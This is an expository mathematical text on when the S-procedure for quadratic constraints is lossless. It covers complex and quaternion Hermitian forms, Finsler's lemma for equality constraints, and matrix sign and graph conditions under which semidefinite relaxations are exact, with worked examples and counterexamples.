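Over the complex numbers, the S-procedure is lossless for two constraints on forms whenever there is a Slater point. Polyak's theorem for real forms also requires at least three variables and a positive definite combination of the forms. A complex number has two real components, which gives more freedom in turning a solution of the semidefinite relaxation into a single vector. Quaternions have four components and allow four constraints.

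A complex matrix A is Hermitian if it equals its own conjugate transpose A*. The Hermitian form z*Az is then a real number for every complex vector z, so it can appear in an inequality. In two variables it looks like

a|z₁|² + c|z₂|² + 2Re(b z̄₁z₂),

where a and c are real and b is complex. The multipliers are still real numbers, and the definitions of a Slater point, the joint image and a positive semidefinite matrix carry over unchanged. Control engineers use complex vectors for the amplitude and phase of signals at one frequency, for instance in problems with uncertainty blocks.

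The oldest result is the Hausdorff-Toeplitz theorem, which Pólik and Terlaky date to the late 1910s. Two Hermitian forms map the complex unit sphere onto a convex set, whatever the number of variables. Brickman's real version needs at least three, because x₁² − x₂² and 2x₁x₂ map the real unit circle onto a circle. To see what complex vectors change, take

p = |z₁|² − |z₂|², q = 2Re(z̄₁z₂), r = 2Im(z̄₁z₂).

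For real vectors, r is zero and p and q are the two real forms. For all complex vectors, p² + q² + r² = (|z₁|² + |z₂|²)². For unit vectors, the triples (p, q, r) therefore cover the surface of a ball, and the pairs (p, q) form its projection, a full disc. The unit vector (1, i)/√2 maps to the centre of the disc.

Without the restriction to unit vectors, the joint image of three Hermitian forms is convex, so the hyperplane argument shows that the S-procedure is lossless for f and two constraints. *Quaternion matrix decomposition and its theoretical implications* (He, Jiang and Zhu, 2021) attributes the convexity result to Brickman. *On the tightness of an SDP relaxation for homogeneous QCQP* (Ai, Liang and Yuan, 2023) credits the complex S-lemma to Fradkov and Yakubovich, who worked on it in the early 1970s. With three or more complex constraints, the S-procedure is in general lossy, according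 to Fradkov's *Conic S-Procedure and Constrained Dissipativity*.

### The count

The rank count for real forms needs only one change. If X = VV* is a rank-r solution of the relaxation, the r × r matrix H in V(I + tH)V* is now Hermitian. Keeping the values of f and all m constraints fixed imposes m + 1 linear equations on H, and the rank can be reduced if H has more than m + 1 free real entries. The rank can't drop to zero, because f stays negative.

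The last step, from rank two to rank one, is the hardest because H is then smallest and has the fewest free parameters. A 2 × 2 Hermitian matrix has two real diagonal entries and one free off-diagonal entry. If that off-diagonal entry has d real components, the matrix has d + 2 free real parameters, which is 3 for real numbers, 4 for complex numbers and 6 for quaternions. The rank drops to one if m + 1 < d + 2, or m ≤ d. Hence the S-procedure is lossless for up to one constraint over the real numbers, two over the complex numbers and four over the quaternions.

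A quaternion has the form a + bi + cj + dk, where a, b, c and d are real and i² = j² = k² = ijk = −1. Quaternion multiplication depends on the order of the factors, but a quaternion matrix that equals its conjugate transpose still gives a quadratic form with real values. For such forms, He and colleagues prove that the S-procedure with four constraints is lossless if there is a Slater point, and that the joint image of five forms is convex for any number of variables.

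Their proof also gives an algorithm, which extends the rotation recipe for one real constraint. We write X as a sum of terms ppᵀ in the real case, or pp* here, and want every vector in the sum to give each constraint matrix Bₖ an equal share of its total Bₖ•X. Suppose this already holds for B₁, but B₂ has too large a value at p and too small a value at q. We replace the two vectors by

(pω + q)/√(1 + |ω|²) and (−p + qω̄)/√(1 + |ω|²),

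which leaves pp* + qq* unchanged for every number ω. The first new vector keeps the right value of B₁ if Re(ω̄ p*B₁q) = 0. For a complex ω this is one linear equation in two components, so it fixes the direction of ω but not its length. Some length then gives B₂ the right value too. Huang and Zhang found this complex version. With quaternions, three linear equations preserve B₁, B₂ and B₃ and still leave a direction for ω, whose length takes care of B₄. At the end every vector satisfies all the constraints, and f is negative at one of them, as in the real recipe.

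The quaternion results cover only Hermitian forms. A general complex matrix C splits into two Hermitian parts, so the values z*Cz at unit vectors z form a convex set by the Hausdorff-Toeplitz theorem. For a general quaternion matrix this set need not be convex, as *A note on convexity of sections of quaternionic numerical range* (2018) points out. For example, if the matrix is 1 × 1 with entry i, the values x̄ix at unit quaternions x form a sphere without its interior.

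### Why the limits are sharp

The forms p, q and r also show that three complex constraints can be lossy. If p ≥ 0, q ≥ 0 and r ≥ 0, then

p + q + r ≥ |z₁|² + |z₂|²,

because the square of a sum of nonnegative numbers is at least the sum of their squares. There is a Slater point at (2, 1 + i), where p = 2 and q = r = 4. The function to prove nonnegative is f = p + q + r − |z₁|² − |z₂|², whose matrix has trace −2. The matrices of p, q and r have trace zero, so every weighted sum has trace −2 and cannot be positive semidefinite. No multipliers exist.

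Dropping r and using real vectors gives an example with two real constraints. For quaternions, z̄₁z₂ has four components instead of two, and the same argument gives an example with five constraints. In each case, the examples show that the S-procedure can be lossy with d + 1 constraints, one more than the limit d.

### One more constraint

As in the real case, the S-procedure remains lossless with one more constraint if there are at least three variables and some combination of the forms is positive definite. Au-Yeung and Poon showed in 1979 that three Hermitian forms map the complex unit sphere onto a convex set if there are at least three variables. *The generalized numerical range of a set of matrices* (2018) states the same result and notes that it can fail with two variables, as it does for p, q and r. The cone argument that led from Brickman's theorem to Polyak's then shows that the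 joint image of four forms is convex, so the S-procedure is lossless with three constraints.

The third variable again guarantees the path used in Brickman's proof. For an X of rank two, the complex rotation procedure gives the endpoints u and v, and two forms must now stay zero along the path between them, instead of one. In two variables, the two forms may vanish only at u, v and their multiples, so there may be no such path. With three or more variables, the set of nonzero vectors where two Hermitian forms vanish is always connected.

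Ai and colleagues confirm the count of three constraints. In their version, suppose there are at least three variables and no nonzero positive semidefinite Y gives all four Hermitian matrices the value zero. Then any positive semidefinite X can be replaced by some xx* that gives the same four values. By the criterion in the previous section, no such Y exists exactly when some linear combination of the four matrices is positive definite. For quaternions, He and colleagues quote Au-Yeung and Poon's theorem that the image of the unit sphere under five forms is convex unless there are exactly two variables. The cone argument extends this to six forms, which allows five constraints.

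| | Real | Complex | Quaternion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real components per number | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Free entries of a 2 × 2 Hermitian matrix | 3 | 4 | 6 |
| Lossless constraints on forms, with a Slater point | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| The same, with a positive definite combination and at least three variables | 2 | 3 | 5 |

Both extra assumptions matter. In the example with p, q and r, the combination p + q + r − f is positive definite, but there are only two variables. Adding a variable z₃ that appears in none of the forms removes the positive definite combination, and there are still no multipliers. If we also add a fourth constraint |z₃|² ≤ |z₁|² + |z₂|², both assumptions hold, because

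2(p + q + r − f) + |z₃|² − |z₁|² − |z₂|² = |z₁|² + |z₂|² + |z₃|².

The implication remains true, and (2, 1 + i, 0) is a Slater point. But the values of any weighted sum at (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) add up to −2 − 2y₄, which is negative, so the weighted sum is negative at one or both points. The S-procedure can therefore be lossy with a fourth complex constraint even then.

The result for three Hermitian forms also extends Finsler's test for common zeros, which works for at most two real forms. Pólik and Terlaky state that, with at least three variables, three Hermitian forms have no common zero except the origin if and only if some linear combination of their matrices is definite. The forms in the earlier real counterexample, x₁² − x₂², 2x₁x₂ and x₃² − x₁², have no common zero among nonzero real vectors, but their complex versions all vanish at (1, i, 1).

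### Constants and linear terms

If the forms have constants added, Ai and colleagues need no third variable for the extra constraint. They assume instead that A + μ₁B₁ + μ₂B₂ + μ₃B₃ is positive definite for some positive weights, and that the relaxation has a Slater point. Let M be the weighted sum at the best multipliers. An optimal X of the relaxation then satisfies M•X = 0. Every matrix V(I + tH)V* used to reduce the rank of X satisfies the same equation, so the constraint values already determine the value of f. H therefore has to satisfy only m equations instead of m + 1.

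They also give an exact test for one more constraint, for a total of three real or four complex constraints. The relaxation misses the true minimum, or the original problem has no solution, exactly when every inequality has a nonzero multiplier, M has exactly two zero eigenvalues, X has rank two, and the constraint matrices are linearly independent on the plane where M vanishes. X is then the only matrix on that plane with the required values, so no vector can replace it. If M has more than two zero eigenvalues, the third variable is available again and a suitable vector exists.

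Linear terms are easier to handle over the complex numbers. In the real case, homogenising two constraints can make a true implication false, because the two linear terms can require opposite signs of a scaling factor λ. A complex λ only has to satisfy Re(λβ₁) ≤ 0 and Re(λβ₂) ≤ 0 for two given numbers β₁ and β₂, and some nonzero λ always does. The S-procedure is therefore lossless for two constraints with linear terms if there is a Slater point. Beck and Eldar (2006) prove the corresponding result for minimisation problems in *Strong Duality in Nonconvex Quadratic Optimization with Two Quadratic Constraints*. Over the quaternions, λ has four components, which is enough for four constraints, and He et al. prove that the relaxation is exact in that case too.

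### Real matrices at complex vectors

The limits are higher if the vectors are complex but all the matrices are real and symmetric. For z = x + iy, the cross terms cancel and

z*Az = xᵀAx + yᵀAy = A•(xxᵀ + yyᵀ).

Every real positive semidefinite matrix of rank at most two has the form xxᵀ + yyᵀ. Once we reduce a solution X of the relaxation to rank at most two, it therefore gives a complex vector x + iy, and we can skip the last and hardest step, which reduces the rank from two to one.

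The step that now matters is from rank three to rank two. A real symmetric 3 × 3 matrix has six free entries, so the step works if m + 1 < 6, which allows four constraints. A general theorem by Pólik and Terlaky also allows four, or five if there are at least four variables and a positive definite combination. The sentence after their theorem mistakenly gives these numbers as three and four. With four constraints there are five fixed values, and their rank bound is then (√41 − 1)/2, about 2.7, so some solution has rank at most two. With five constraints there are six fixed values, and Barvinok's theorem still gives rank two if there are at least four variables and the set of solutions is bounded, which a positive definite combination ensures.

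With only three variables, five constraints can be lossy. The real symmetric 3 × 3 matrices of trace 3 form a five-dimensional space, in which six linear inequalities can enclose a small simplex around the identity. If the simplex is small enough, every matrix in it is positive definite and so has rank three. We use five of the inequalities as constraints and the sixth as the condition that f is negative. No complex vector satisfies all six, so the implication is true. The region defined by the five constraints alone extends beyond the simplex and contains matrices of rank two, which supply a Slater point. But the identity satisfies all six inequalities of the relaxation, so there are no multipliers.

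### Making a real problem complex

Allowing complex vectors in a real problem does not ensure that one of these theorems will give multipliers. The theorems guarantee multipliers only if the implication holds at every feasible complex vector, and an implication that is true for real vectors may fail at some complex ones. The same multipliers work in both cases, since a real matrix that is nonnegative on all real vectors is also nonnegative on all complex ones.

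In both real counterexamples from the previous sections, a complex vector satisfies the constraints and makes f negative. In the two-variable example with λ = 1.1, each form equals its trace at (1, i). All three traces are negative, so (1, i) satisfies both constraints and makes f negative. In the example with three constraints, let ω be the complex cube root of one with real part −1/2. At (1, ω, ω²), each constraint equals −0.1 and f equals −0.3. The S-procedure is lossless over complex vectors for up to four constraints with real matrices, so every real failure of this size with a Slater point has such a complex vector.

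Ai and colleagues consider the problem of minimizing x₂² subject to x₁² = x₂², 2x₁x₂ = 0 and x₁² + x₂² ≥ 2. It has no real solution, because the two equations force x₁ = x₂ = 0, which contradicts the inequality. The complex version has the solution (1, i) with value 1, which is also the optimal value of the relaxation.

When the functions have linear terms, we can see in the plane which points complex variables add. In the earlier problem with two intervals, −2t² + 3t subject to t² − t ≤ 1 and t² − 3t ≤ 1 had a minimum of about −1.09, but the best bound from multipliers was −2. For complex t, we replace t² by |t|² and t by Re t in the linear terms, and the intervals become discs with centres 1/2 and 3/2. Their boundary circles cross at t = i and t = −i, where the objective is −2. The multipliers therefore give the exact minimum of the complex problem, and the gap of 0.91 arises from the added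 points. Beck and Eldar obtain their condition for real problems by comparing the real and complex images of the quadratic functions, which identifies cases where a real vector can replace the complex one.

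## What changes when the constraints are equalities?

An equality h(x) = 0 is the pair of inequalities h(x) ≤ 0 and −h(x) ≤ 0. If these have multipliers y₊ and y₋, the S-procedure adds (y₊ − y₋)h to f, so the equality's multiplier, y₊ − y₋, can be any real number. Since h and −h cannot both be negative, the pair never has a Slater point, and the theorems of the previous sections do not apply directly.

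### Finsler's lemma

Let A and B be symmetric matrices. By Finsler's lemma, if xᵀAx > 0 for every nonzero x with xᵀBx = 0, then A + yB is positive definite for some real y. The converse holds because xᵀAx = xᵀ(A + yB)x whenever xᵀBx = 0.

For example, let f = 2x₁² − x₂² and h = x₁² − x₂². Where h = 0, f equals x₁², which is positive unless x = 0. The sum f + yh = (2 + y)x₁² − (1 + y)x₂² is positive definite exactly when −2 < y < −1, so the multiplier must be negative. A nonnegative multiplier would show that h ≤ 0 implies f ≥ 0, which is false because h and f are both −1 at (0, 1).

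The proof uses Dines's theorem that the joint image M, the set of all pairs F(x) = (xᵀAx, xᵀBx), is a convex cone in the plane. By hypothesis, the two forms vanish together only at x = 0. Flores-Bazán and Opazo (2015), in *Joint-range convexity for a pair of inhomogeneous quadratic functions*, quote a further result of Dines that in this case M is either the whole plane or a closed cone that contains no line through the origin.

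M is closed because F maps the unit sphere onto a closed, bounded set that misses the origin, and M is the cone over that set. Now suppose M contains a full line. Then F(u) = p and F(v) = −p for some vectors u and v and some p ≠ 0, and

F(αu + βv) = (α² − β²)p + 2αβq, where q = (uᵀAv, uᵀBv).

If q were a multiple of p, some α and β, not both zero, would make the right-hand side zero, and αu + βv would be a common zero. So q is not a multiple of p. Since α² − β² and 2αβ together take every pair of real values, M is the whole plane.

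Under Finsler's hypothesis, M contains no point of the left half of the horizontal axis except the origin. M is therefore not the whole plane, so it must be a closed sector with an angle of less than 180 degrees. We need a number y such that r + ys > 0 at every point (r, s) of M except the origin.

If xᵀBx takes both signs, the sector has points above and below the horizontal axis, so it contains the right half of that axis. A line that touches the sector only at the origin then cannot be horizontal, so it has an equation r + ys = 0. The rest of the sector lies on the same side of this line as (1, 0), where r + ys is positive. If xᵀBx is never negative, the sector lies in the upper half-plane at a positive angle from the left half-axis, and every sufficiently large y works. If xᵀBx is never positive, every sufficiently negative y works.

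### Where the non-strict version needs more

Suppose xᵀAx ≥ 0 wherever xᵀBx = 0. If xᵀBx takes both positive and negative values, then A + yB is positive semidefinite for some y. The separation argument from the first section proves this, because M is convex and contains no point (r, 0) with r < 0. The weight on xᵀAx cannot be zero, since xᵀBx would then have only one sign.

If xᵀBx has only one sign, there may be no multiplier. *S-Lemma with Equality and Its Applications* (Xia, Wang and Sheu, 2014) gives the example f = x₁x₂ and h = −x₁². The constraint h = 0 forces x₁ = 0, where f is zero, but for every multiplier y, x₁x₂ − yx₁² is negative at some x. The strict lemma does not apply because f is zero, not positive, at the feasible vector (0, 1). The paper also shows that a multiplier exists if we add an arbitrarily small error ε(|x|² + 1) to f, though the multiplier may grow without limit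 as ε shrinks. In this example, ε = 0.01 requires a multiplier of about −25.

In *A Unified Non-Strict Finsler Lemma* (2024), Meijer, Scheres and colleagues showed that, for every B, a multiplier exists if and only if the implication holds and every x with Bx = 0 and xᵀAx = 0 also satisfies Ax = 0. The last requirement is necessary because if A + yB is positive semidefinite, then any x at which its form is zero satisfies (A + yB)x = 0, and Bx = 0 leaves Ax = 0. In the example, x = (0, 1) satisfies Bx = 0 and xᵀAx = 0, but Ax = (1/2, 0). Meijer and colleagues wanted a single condition because B may contain unknowns in design problems, so an engineer may not know in advance whether its form takes both signs.

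### Any number of linear equations

A system of linear equations Nx = 0 holds exactly when |Nx|² = xᵀNᵀNx = 0. This is one quadratic equality, however many rows N has, so Finsler's lemma with B = NᵀN covers them all. Let Z be a matrix whose columns form a basis of the null space of N, the set of solutions of Nx = 0. The following statements are then equivalent:

- xᵀAx > 0 for every nonzero x with Nx = 0.
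- ZᵀAZ is positive definite.
- A + yNᵀN is positive definite for some real y.
- A + XN + NᵀXᵀ is positive definite for some matrix X.

The second statement is the first with x = Zw, and Finsler's lemma gives the third. Setting X = (y/2)Nᵀ turns the third into the fourth. The fourth implies the first because the terms with X vanish wherever Nx = 0. Control engineers often call this list Finsler's lemma, but *Existence of Continuous or Constant Finsler's Variables for Parameter-Dependent Systems* (2017) notes that Finsler treated the more general case of an indefinite B.

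As an example, take f = x₁x₂ + x₂x₃ + x₃x₁ with the equations x₁ = x₂ and x₂ = x₃. The null space consists of the multiples of (1, 1, 1), where f = 3 at (1, 1, 1) itself, so ZᵀAZ is the number 3. On the whole space f is indefinite, with eigenvalues 1, −1/2 and −1/2. Now add

y|Nx|² = y(x₁ − x₂)² + y(x₂ − x₃)².

The vectors (1, 1, 1), (1, 0, −1) and (1, −2, 1) are eigenvectors of both A and NᵀN, so the eigenvalues of A + yNᵀN are 1, y − 1/2 and 3y − 1/2. The sum is positive definite exactly when y > 1/2, so one multiplier is enough for the two equations.

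When the inequality is not strict, the matrix X can give a proof in some cases where the number y cannot. Since xᵀ(XN + NᵀXᵀ)x = 2(Xᵀx)ᵀ(Nx), X multiplies each equation by a linear function of x, while y only multiplies its square by a constant. For example, let f = x₁x₂ with the constraint x₁ = 0. Adding a multiple of x₁² to f never makes it nonnegative for all x, but multiplying the equation by −x₂ and adding the result to f gives zero, which proves that f ≥ 0 where x₁ = 0.

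This always works for linear equations, even when f and the equations have linear and constant terms. Suppose f ≥ 0 on the solution set of some linear equations. We choose coordinates in which the equations read x₁ = 0, ..., xₖ = 0, and collect every term of f that contains one of these variables. That gives

f(x) = x₁ℓ₁(x) + ... + xₖℓₖ(x) + r(xₖ₊₁, ..., xₙ),

where each ℓᵢ has degree at most one. The remainder r is f restricted to the solution set, so it is never negative. Subtracting the products xᵢℓᵢ from f therefore leaves a nonnegative quadratic function, with no further assumption.

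If a problem has linear equations as well as quadratic constraints, we can substitute x = x₀ + Zw, where x₀ is one solution of the equations and the columns of Z form a basis for the null space of their coefficient matrix, and apply the earlier theorems in w. Pólik and Terlaky state the S-lemma in this form, with a Slater point that also satisfies the equations. The affine maps between the layers of a neural network are equations of this kind. Substitution can make a theorem's conditions easier or harder to meet. Polyak's theorem, for instance, then requires a linear combination of the quadratic forms to be positive definite only on the null space, but at least three variables must remain.

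Linear inequalities are harder, because a factor that multiplies an inequality must have a known sign wherever the other constraints hold. Pólik and Terlaky give a theorem for one linear inequality and one convex quadratic constraint. The factor in their theorem is a linear function that is nonnegative wherever the quadratic constraint holds. They remark that the resulting problem is no easier than the original.

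### One equality with linear terms

Let f and h be any quadratic functions, and suppose h takes both positive and negative values. Xia and colleagues proved that if f ≥ 0 wherever h = 0, then there is a real y for which f + yh ≥ 0 everywhere, except when h is linear and the matrix A of f has exactly one negative eigenvalue.

Their example of the exception is f = x₁² − x₂² with the constraint x₂ = 0. When x₂ = 0, f = x₁² ≥ 0, but f + yx₂ = x₁² − x₂² + yx₂ is unbounded below for every constant y. Multiplying the constraint by x₂ instead of a constant removes the loss, since f + x₂ · x₂ = x₁².

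A curved constraint does not have this problem. If we bend the line slightly to x₂ = εx₁², with ε > 0, then f = x₁² − ε²x₁⁴ on the constraint, which is negative when |x₁| > 1/ε. The implication is now false, so no multiplier is required. The proof of the theorem generalises this example. If no multiplier exists, the homogenised implication fails at τ = 0, so there is a direction v with vᵀBv = 0 and vᵀAv < 0, where B is the matrix of h. When B is not zero, Xia and colleagues construct a line or curve within the set h = 0 along which the term vᵀAv dominates and f decreases without bound.

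*Last two pieces of the puzzle for unsolvability of a system* (Wang, Sheu and Nguyen, 2026) describes an equivalent geometric test from 2019. The exception occurs exactly when the region f < 0 consists of two separate pieces, with h positive on one and negative on the other. For f = x₁² − x₂², these pieces are the wedges above and below the line x₂ = 0. At the points (0, 1) and (0, −1), the pair (f, h) takes the values (−1, 1) and (−1, −1). An x at which (f, h) equalled their midpoint, (−1, 0), would refute the implication, but no such x exists.

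If h never changes sign, the solutions of h = 0 are its minimisers or maximisers. They satisfy a system of linear equations, which the method above handles without loss.

The theorem for equalities implies the S-lemma for inequalities. The inequality g(x) ≤ 0 holds exactly when g(x) + z² = 0 for some real z. The z² term rules out the exception, and if g has a Slater point, g(x) + z² takes both signs. The theorem then gives a y with f(x) + yg(x) + yz² ≥ 0 for all x and z. Letting z grow shows that y ≥ 0, and setting z = 0 gives the S-lemma.

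Another consequence concerns two bounds on the same quadratic function, l ≤ h(x) ≤ u. Xia and colleagues report a theorem by Wang and Xia that such bounds are lossless if some x satisfies both strictly, except in some cases where h is linear and A has exactly one negative eigenvalue. The first section's example of 1 − x² on the interval −1 ≤ x ≤ 1 is one of these exceptions. Two inequalities with linear terms that don't bound the same function can also be lossy, as the problem with two intervals showed.

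The strict version is less reliable once there are linear terms, as *A Matrix Finsler's Lemma with Applications to Data-Driven Control* (2021) also points out. Wang and colleagues give the example f = x₁² − x₁x₂ + 1 and h = x₁x₂ − 1. Where h = 0, x₁ cannot be zero, so f = x₁² > 0. But f + h = x₁² is zero on the line x₁ = 0, and f + yh takes negative values for every y other than 1. No combination f + yh can be positive everywhere because f comes arbitrarily close to zero on the curve h = 0.

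We can still prove that f is positive with one extra check. f and h cannot both be zero at any x, because f + h would then be zero, which requires x₁ = 0, and h = −1 wherever x₁ = 0. Wang and colleagues prove that, when h takes both signs, f > 0 wherever h = 0 if and only if one of three conditions holds: some combination f + yh is positive everywhere, exactly one such combination is nonnegative everywhere and h keeps one sign on its zeros, or h is linear and separates the region f ≤ 0 into two pieces.

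### Two quadratic equalities

With two quadratic equalities, even the strict version for forms fails. In three variables x, y and t, let

f = t² − x² − y², with the constraints 2xy = 0 and x² − y² = 0.

The first constraint makes x or y zero, and the second then makes the other zero too. Every nonzero feasible point is therefore a multiple of (0, 0, 1), and f = t² is positive there. For any real multipliers α and β, the x, y block of the matrix of f + α(2xy) + β(x² − y²) has diagonal entries β − 1 and −β − 1. This block has trace −2 and therefore a negative eigenvalue, so no choice of multipliers makes the sum even positive semidefinite.

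The proof of Finsler's lemma fails because the joint image is no longer convex. The three forms take the values (−1, 0, 1) at (1, 0, 0) and (−1, 0, −1) at (0, 1, 0). The midpoint of these values, (−1, 0, 0), would be a counterexample to the implication, but no real vector attains it. The complex vector (1, i, 0) satisfies both constraints and gives f = −2, so the implication is false over the complex numbers.

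Polyak's condition is of little use here, because for strict statements about equalities it nearly assumes the conclusion. Suppose μ₀A + μ₁B₁ + μ₂B₂ is positive definite. At a nonzero feasible x, its quadratic form equals μ₀xᵀAx. Since xᵀAx > 0, μ₀ must be positive, and dividing by it gives the multipliers. If there is no nonzero feasible point and there are at least three variables, Finsler's result on common zeros gives a positive definite combination of B₁ and B₂, and adding a large enough multiple of it to any A gives a positive definite matrix.

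It might seem that we could square the two equalities and add them, as we did for linear equations. This does give a single equivalent condition:

(2xy)² + (x² − y²)² = (x² + y²)² = 0.

Finsler's lemma no longer applies, because the square of a quadratic form is quartic, whereas the square of a linear function is quadratic. Adding a multiple c of the quartic to f doesn't prove f ≥ 0 either. When t = 0, the sum f + c(x² + y²)² equals −(x² + y²) + c(x² + y²)², which is negative at nonzero points near the origin for every c.

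If we first multiply f by x² + y² + t², the degrees match and a proof appears:

(x² + y² + t²)f + (x² + y²)² = t⁴.

This proves that f ≥ 0 at every feasible point, but it is not an S-procedure proof. No efficient test is known for whether a general quartic is nonnegative. We can return to degree two by introducing new variables for products such as x², but each new variable adds another quadratic equality.

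## Which matrix structures allow any number of constraints?

The theorems in the previous sections allow only a few independent matrices, but if the matrices have a suitable structure, the S-procedure is lossless for any number of constraints. In the simplest case, the matrices of f and all the gᵢ are positive semidefinite, or equivalently, the functions are convex. If there is also a Slater point, Farkas's theorem gives multipliers for every true implication.

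The enlarged set from the first section is then convex, because the value of each convex function at a weighted average of two points is at most the same weighted average of its values at those points. The hyperplane argument then gives the multipliers. Pólik and Terlaky state the theorem for x in any convex set C, provided the Slater point is not on the edge of C.

We can check the condition by computing the eigenvalues of each matrix. Convex constraints alone are not enough. In the first section's example of 1 − x² on the interval from −1 to 1, both constraints are linear, but f is concave and no multipliers exist.

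### Diagonal matrices and combinations of two matrices

Suppose that f and all the constraints are weighted sums of squares, so that f(x) = Σ aⱼxⱼ² and gᵢ(x) = Σ bᵢⱼxⱼ². With sⱼ = xⱼ², they become linear functions of s, and s can be any vector with nonnegative coordinates. The Farkas lemma for linear inequalities then gives multipliers yᵢ ≥ 0 with

aⱼ + y₁b₁ⱼ + ... + yₘbₘⱼ ≥ 0 for every j,

which makes A + Σ yᵢBᵢ positive semidefinite. No Slater point is necessary. For example, x₁² ≤ 2x₂² and x₂² ≤ 3x₃² imply x₁² ≤ 6x₃², and the multipliers 1 and 2 prove it:

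(6x₃² − x₁²) + (x₁² − 2x₂²) + 2(x₂² − 3x₃²) = 0.

It is enough for one invertible change of variables x = Sw to make all the matrices diagonal, because the change replaces each matrix M with SᵀMS and leaves the valid multipliers unchanged. If some combination P of the matrices is positive definite, such an S exists exactly when the matrices P⁻¹M all commute. A semidefinite solver can find P.

The matrices A, B₁, ..., Bₘ can also all be linear combinations of two fixed matrices P and Q. By Dines's theorem, the pairs (xᵀPx, xᵀQx) form a convex set, so a Slater point gives multipliers by the same argument as for combinations of three matrices. We can check for this structure by writing the entries of each matrix as a row of a table, which must have rank at most two.

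Pólik and Terlaky state this result without assuming a Slater point, but it can fail when there is none. An example is f = x₁x₂ from the previous section, with the constraint x₁ = 0 written as x₁² ≤ 0.

### The sign condition

Sunyoung Kim and Masakazu Kojima showed in *Exact Solutions of Some Nonconvex Quadratic Optimization Problems* (2003) that the semidefinite relaxation is exact for any number of constraints if no off-diagonal entry of A or of any Bᵢ is positive. The diagonal entries can be anything. If the functions have linear terms, the condition applies to the homogenised matrices, whose extra off-diagonal entries are half the linear coefficients, so no linear coefficient may be positive either.

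To prove it, let X be a solution of the relaxation. Because X is positive semidefinite, Xᵢⱼ² ≤ XᵢᵢXⱼⱼ for all i and j. Now set xᵢ = √Xᵢᵢ. The squares xᵢ² equal the diagonal entries of X, and the products xᵢxⱼ are at least as large as the entries Xᵢⱼ. Since each matrix M in the list multiplies these products by numbers that are zero or negative,

xᵀMx ≤ M•X.

This holds for f and all the constraints at once, so the vector x satisfies every constraint and makes f at most A•X, which is negative. If the functions have linear terms, the diagonal entry of X that corresponds to τ must be positive so that we can scale it to 1. If that entry is zero, we first add a small multiple of the Slater point's matrix to X.

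The proof uses only the inequalities Xᵢⱼ² ≤ XᵢᵢXⱼⱼ, not the full requirement that X be positive semidefinite. Kim and Kojima therefore propose a relaxation that keeps only conditions of this kind. They show that it gives the same optimal value for these problems and takes less computation to solve.

As an example, let x₁², x₂² and x₃² all be at most 1. The sum 2(x₁x₂ + x₂x₃ + x₃x₁) is then at most 6. To prove this, we take f = 6 − 2(x₁x₂ + x₂x₃ + x₃x₁), whose off-diagonal entries are all −1, and give each constraint the multiplier 2:

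f + 2(x₁² + x₂² + x₃² − 3) = (x₁ − x₂)² + (x₂ − x₃)² + (x₃ − x₁)².

The sign condition is also a case of Farkas's theorem. If we fix the squares sᵢ = xᵢ², every function in the list takes its least value when all the xᵢ are nonnegative, and for a form with matrix M this value is

Σᵢ Mᵢᵢsᵢ − 2 Σᵢ<ⱼ |Mᵢⱼ|√(sᵢsⱼ).

The function √(sᵢsⱼ) is concave, so this expression is convex in s. Writing the problem in terms of squares therefore makes it convex, as in the diagonal case, where the second sum is zero.

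### Why diagonal constraints are not enough

We can keep the three constraints xᵢ² ≤ 1 and ask instead for the least value of 2(x₁x₂ + x₂x₃ + x₃x₁). It is linear in each variable separately, so it reaches its minimum where every xᵢ is 1 or −1, and that minimum is −2. The best bound from multipliers is −3. The multiplier 1 on each constraint proves this bound, because

3 + 2(x₁x₂ + x₂x₃ + x₃x₁) + (x₁² + x₂² + x₃² − 3) = (x₁ + x₂ + x₃)².

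The matrix X with 1 on the diagonal and −1/2 elsewhere satisfies the relaxed constraints and gives the value −3, so no multipliers can give a better bound than −3. The constraints are diagonal, and the loss comes from the positive off-diagonal entries of the objective. Three real numbers cannot have pairwise opposite signs, so the three products cannot all be negative. The same sign conflict produces the three-variable counterexample in the first section.

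Such conflicts make larger problems hard in general. The max-cut problem is to divide the vertices of a weighted graph into two groups so that the edges between the groups have the greatest total weight. If xᵢ = 1 for vertices in one group and −1 for those in the other, this total is the sum of wᵢⱼ(1 − xᵢxⱼ)/2 over all edges. The constraints xᵢ² = 1 are diagonal, but max-cut is NP-hard. If the S-procedure were lossless with diagonal constraints for every objective, a semidefinite solver could find the value of the best cut efficiently. For a triangle with weights of 1, the best cut has value 2, while the semidefinite relaxation gives 2.25.

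### Signs on a graph

Replacing xᵢ by −xᵢ changes the sign of every off-diagonal entry in row and column i, so the sign condition also covers any problem that such changes can bring into the right form. Somayeh Sojoudi and Javad Lavaei expressed this as a condition on a graph. Each variable is a vertex, and an edge joins i and j if any of the matrices has a nonzero entry there. At each edge, the nonzero entries of all the matrices must have the same sign, which becomes the sign of the edge, and every cycle must contain an even number of positive edges. Changing the sign of a variable reverses the signs of the two edges that meet at its vertex in a cycle, so an even number of positive edges stays even and an odd number stays odd. If such changes can make all the edges negative, every cycle ends with zero positive edges and must therefore have started with an even number.

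*Separable QCQPs and Their Exact SDP Relaxations* (2026) lists three cases that satisfy the condition: any graph with only negative edges, a forest (a graph without cycles) with edges of any sign, and a bipartite graph with only positive edges. The vertices of a bipartite graph fall into two groups with no edges inside either, so each cycle has an even number of edges.

We only need to check the cycles in a cycle basis, a small set of cycles from which we can build all the others. *Separable QCQPs and Their Exact SDP Relaxations* uses such a basis. Chancelier and De Lara give an algorithm that avoids cycles altogether. It picks a sign for one variable, lets each edge determine the sign of the next, and stops if it meets a contradiction. Its running time is proportional to the number of variables and edges.

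For problems with linear terms, τ is a vertex too. If all the matrices are diagonal, the only edges join τ to the other variables, so the graph is a forest. It is then enough that each variable's linear coefficients have the same sign in f and in all the constraints. This explains why, in the first section's example with f = x − x² and the constraint x² ≤ 1, adding x ≤ 0 caused no loss but adding x ≥ 0 did. The coefficient of x is positive in f and in x ≤ 0, but negative in x ≥ 0 when that constraint is written as −x ≤ 0.

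A forest structure does not guarantee that the S-procedure is lossless if the coefficients for an edge have different signs in different quadratic functions. The graph of the two-variable counterexample to Polyak's theorem is a forest with a single edge, but the coefficient of x₁x₂ is −0.282 in f and 0.526 in g₁.

In max-cut, the condition means that some cut contains every edge of positive weight and none of negative weight. Such a cut has the largest possible weight, so the condition describes the cases with no trade-off between edges. It applies again later, to neural networks with nonnegative weights.

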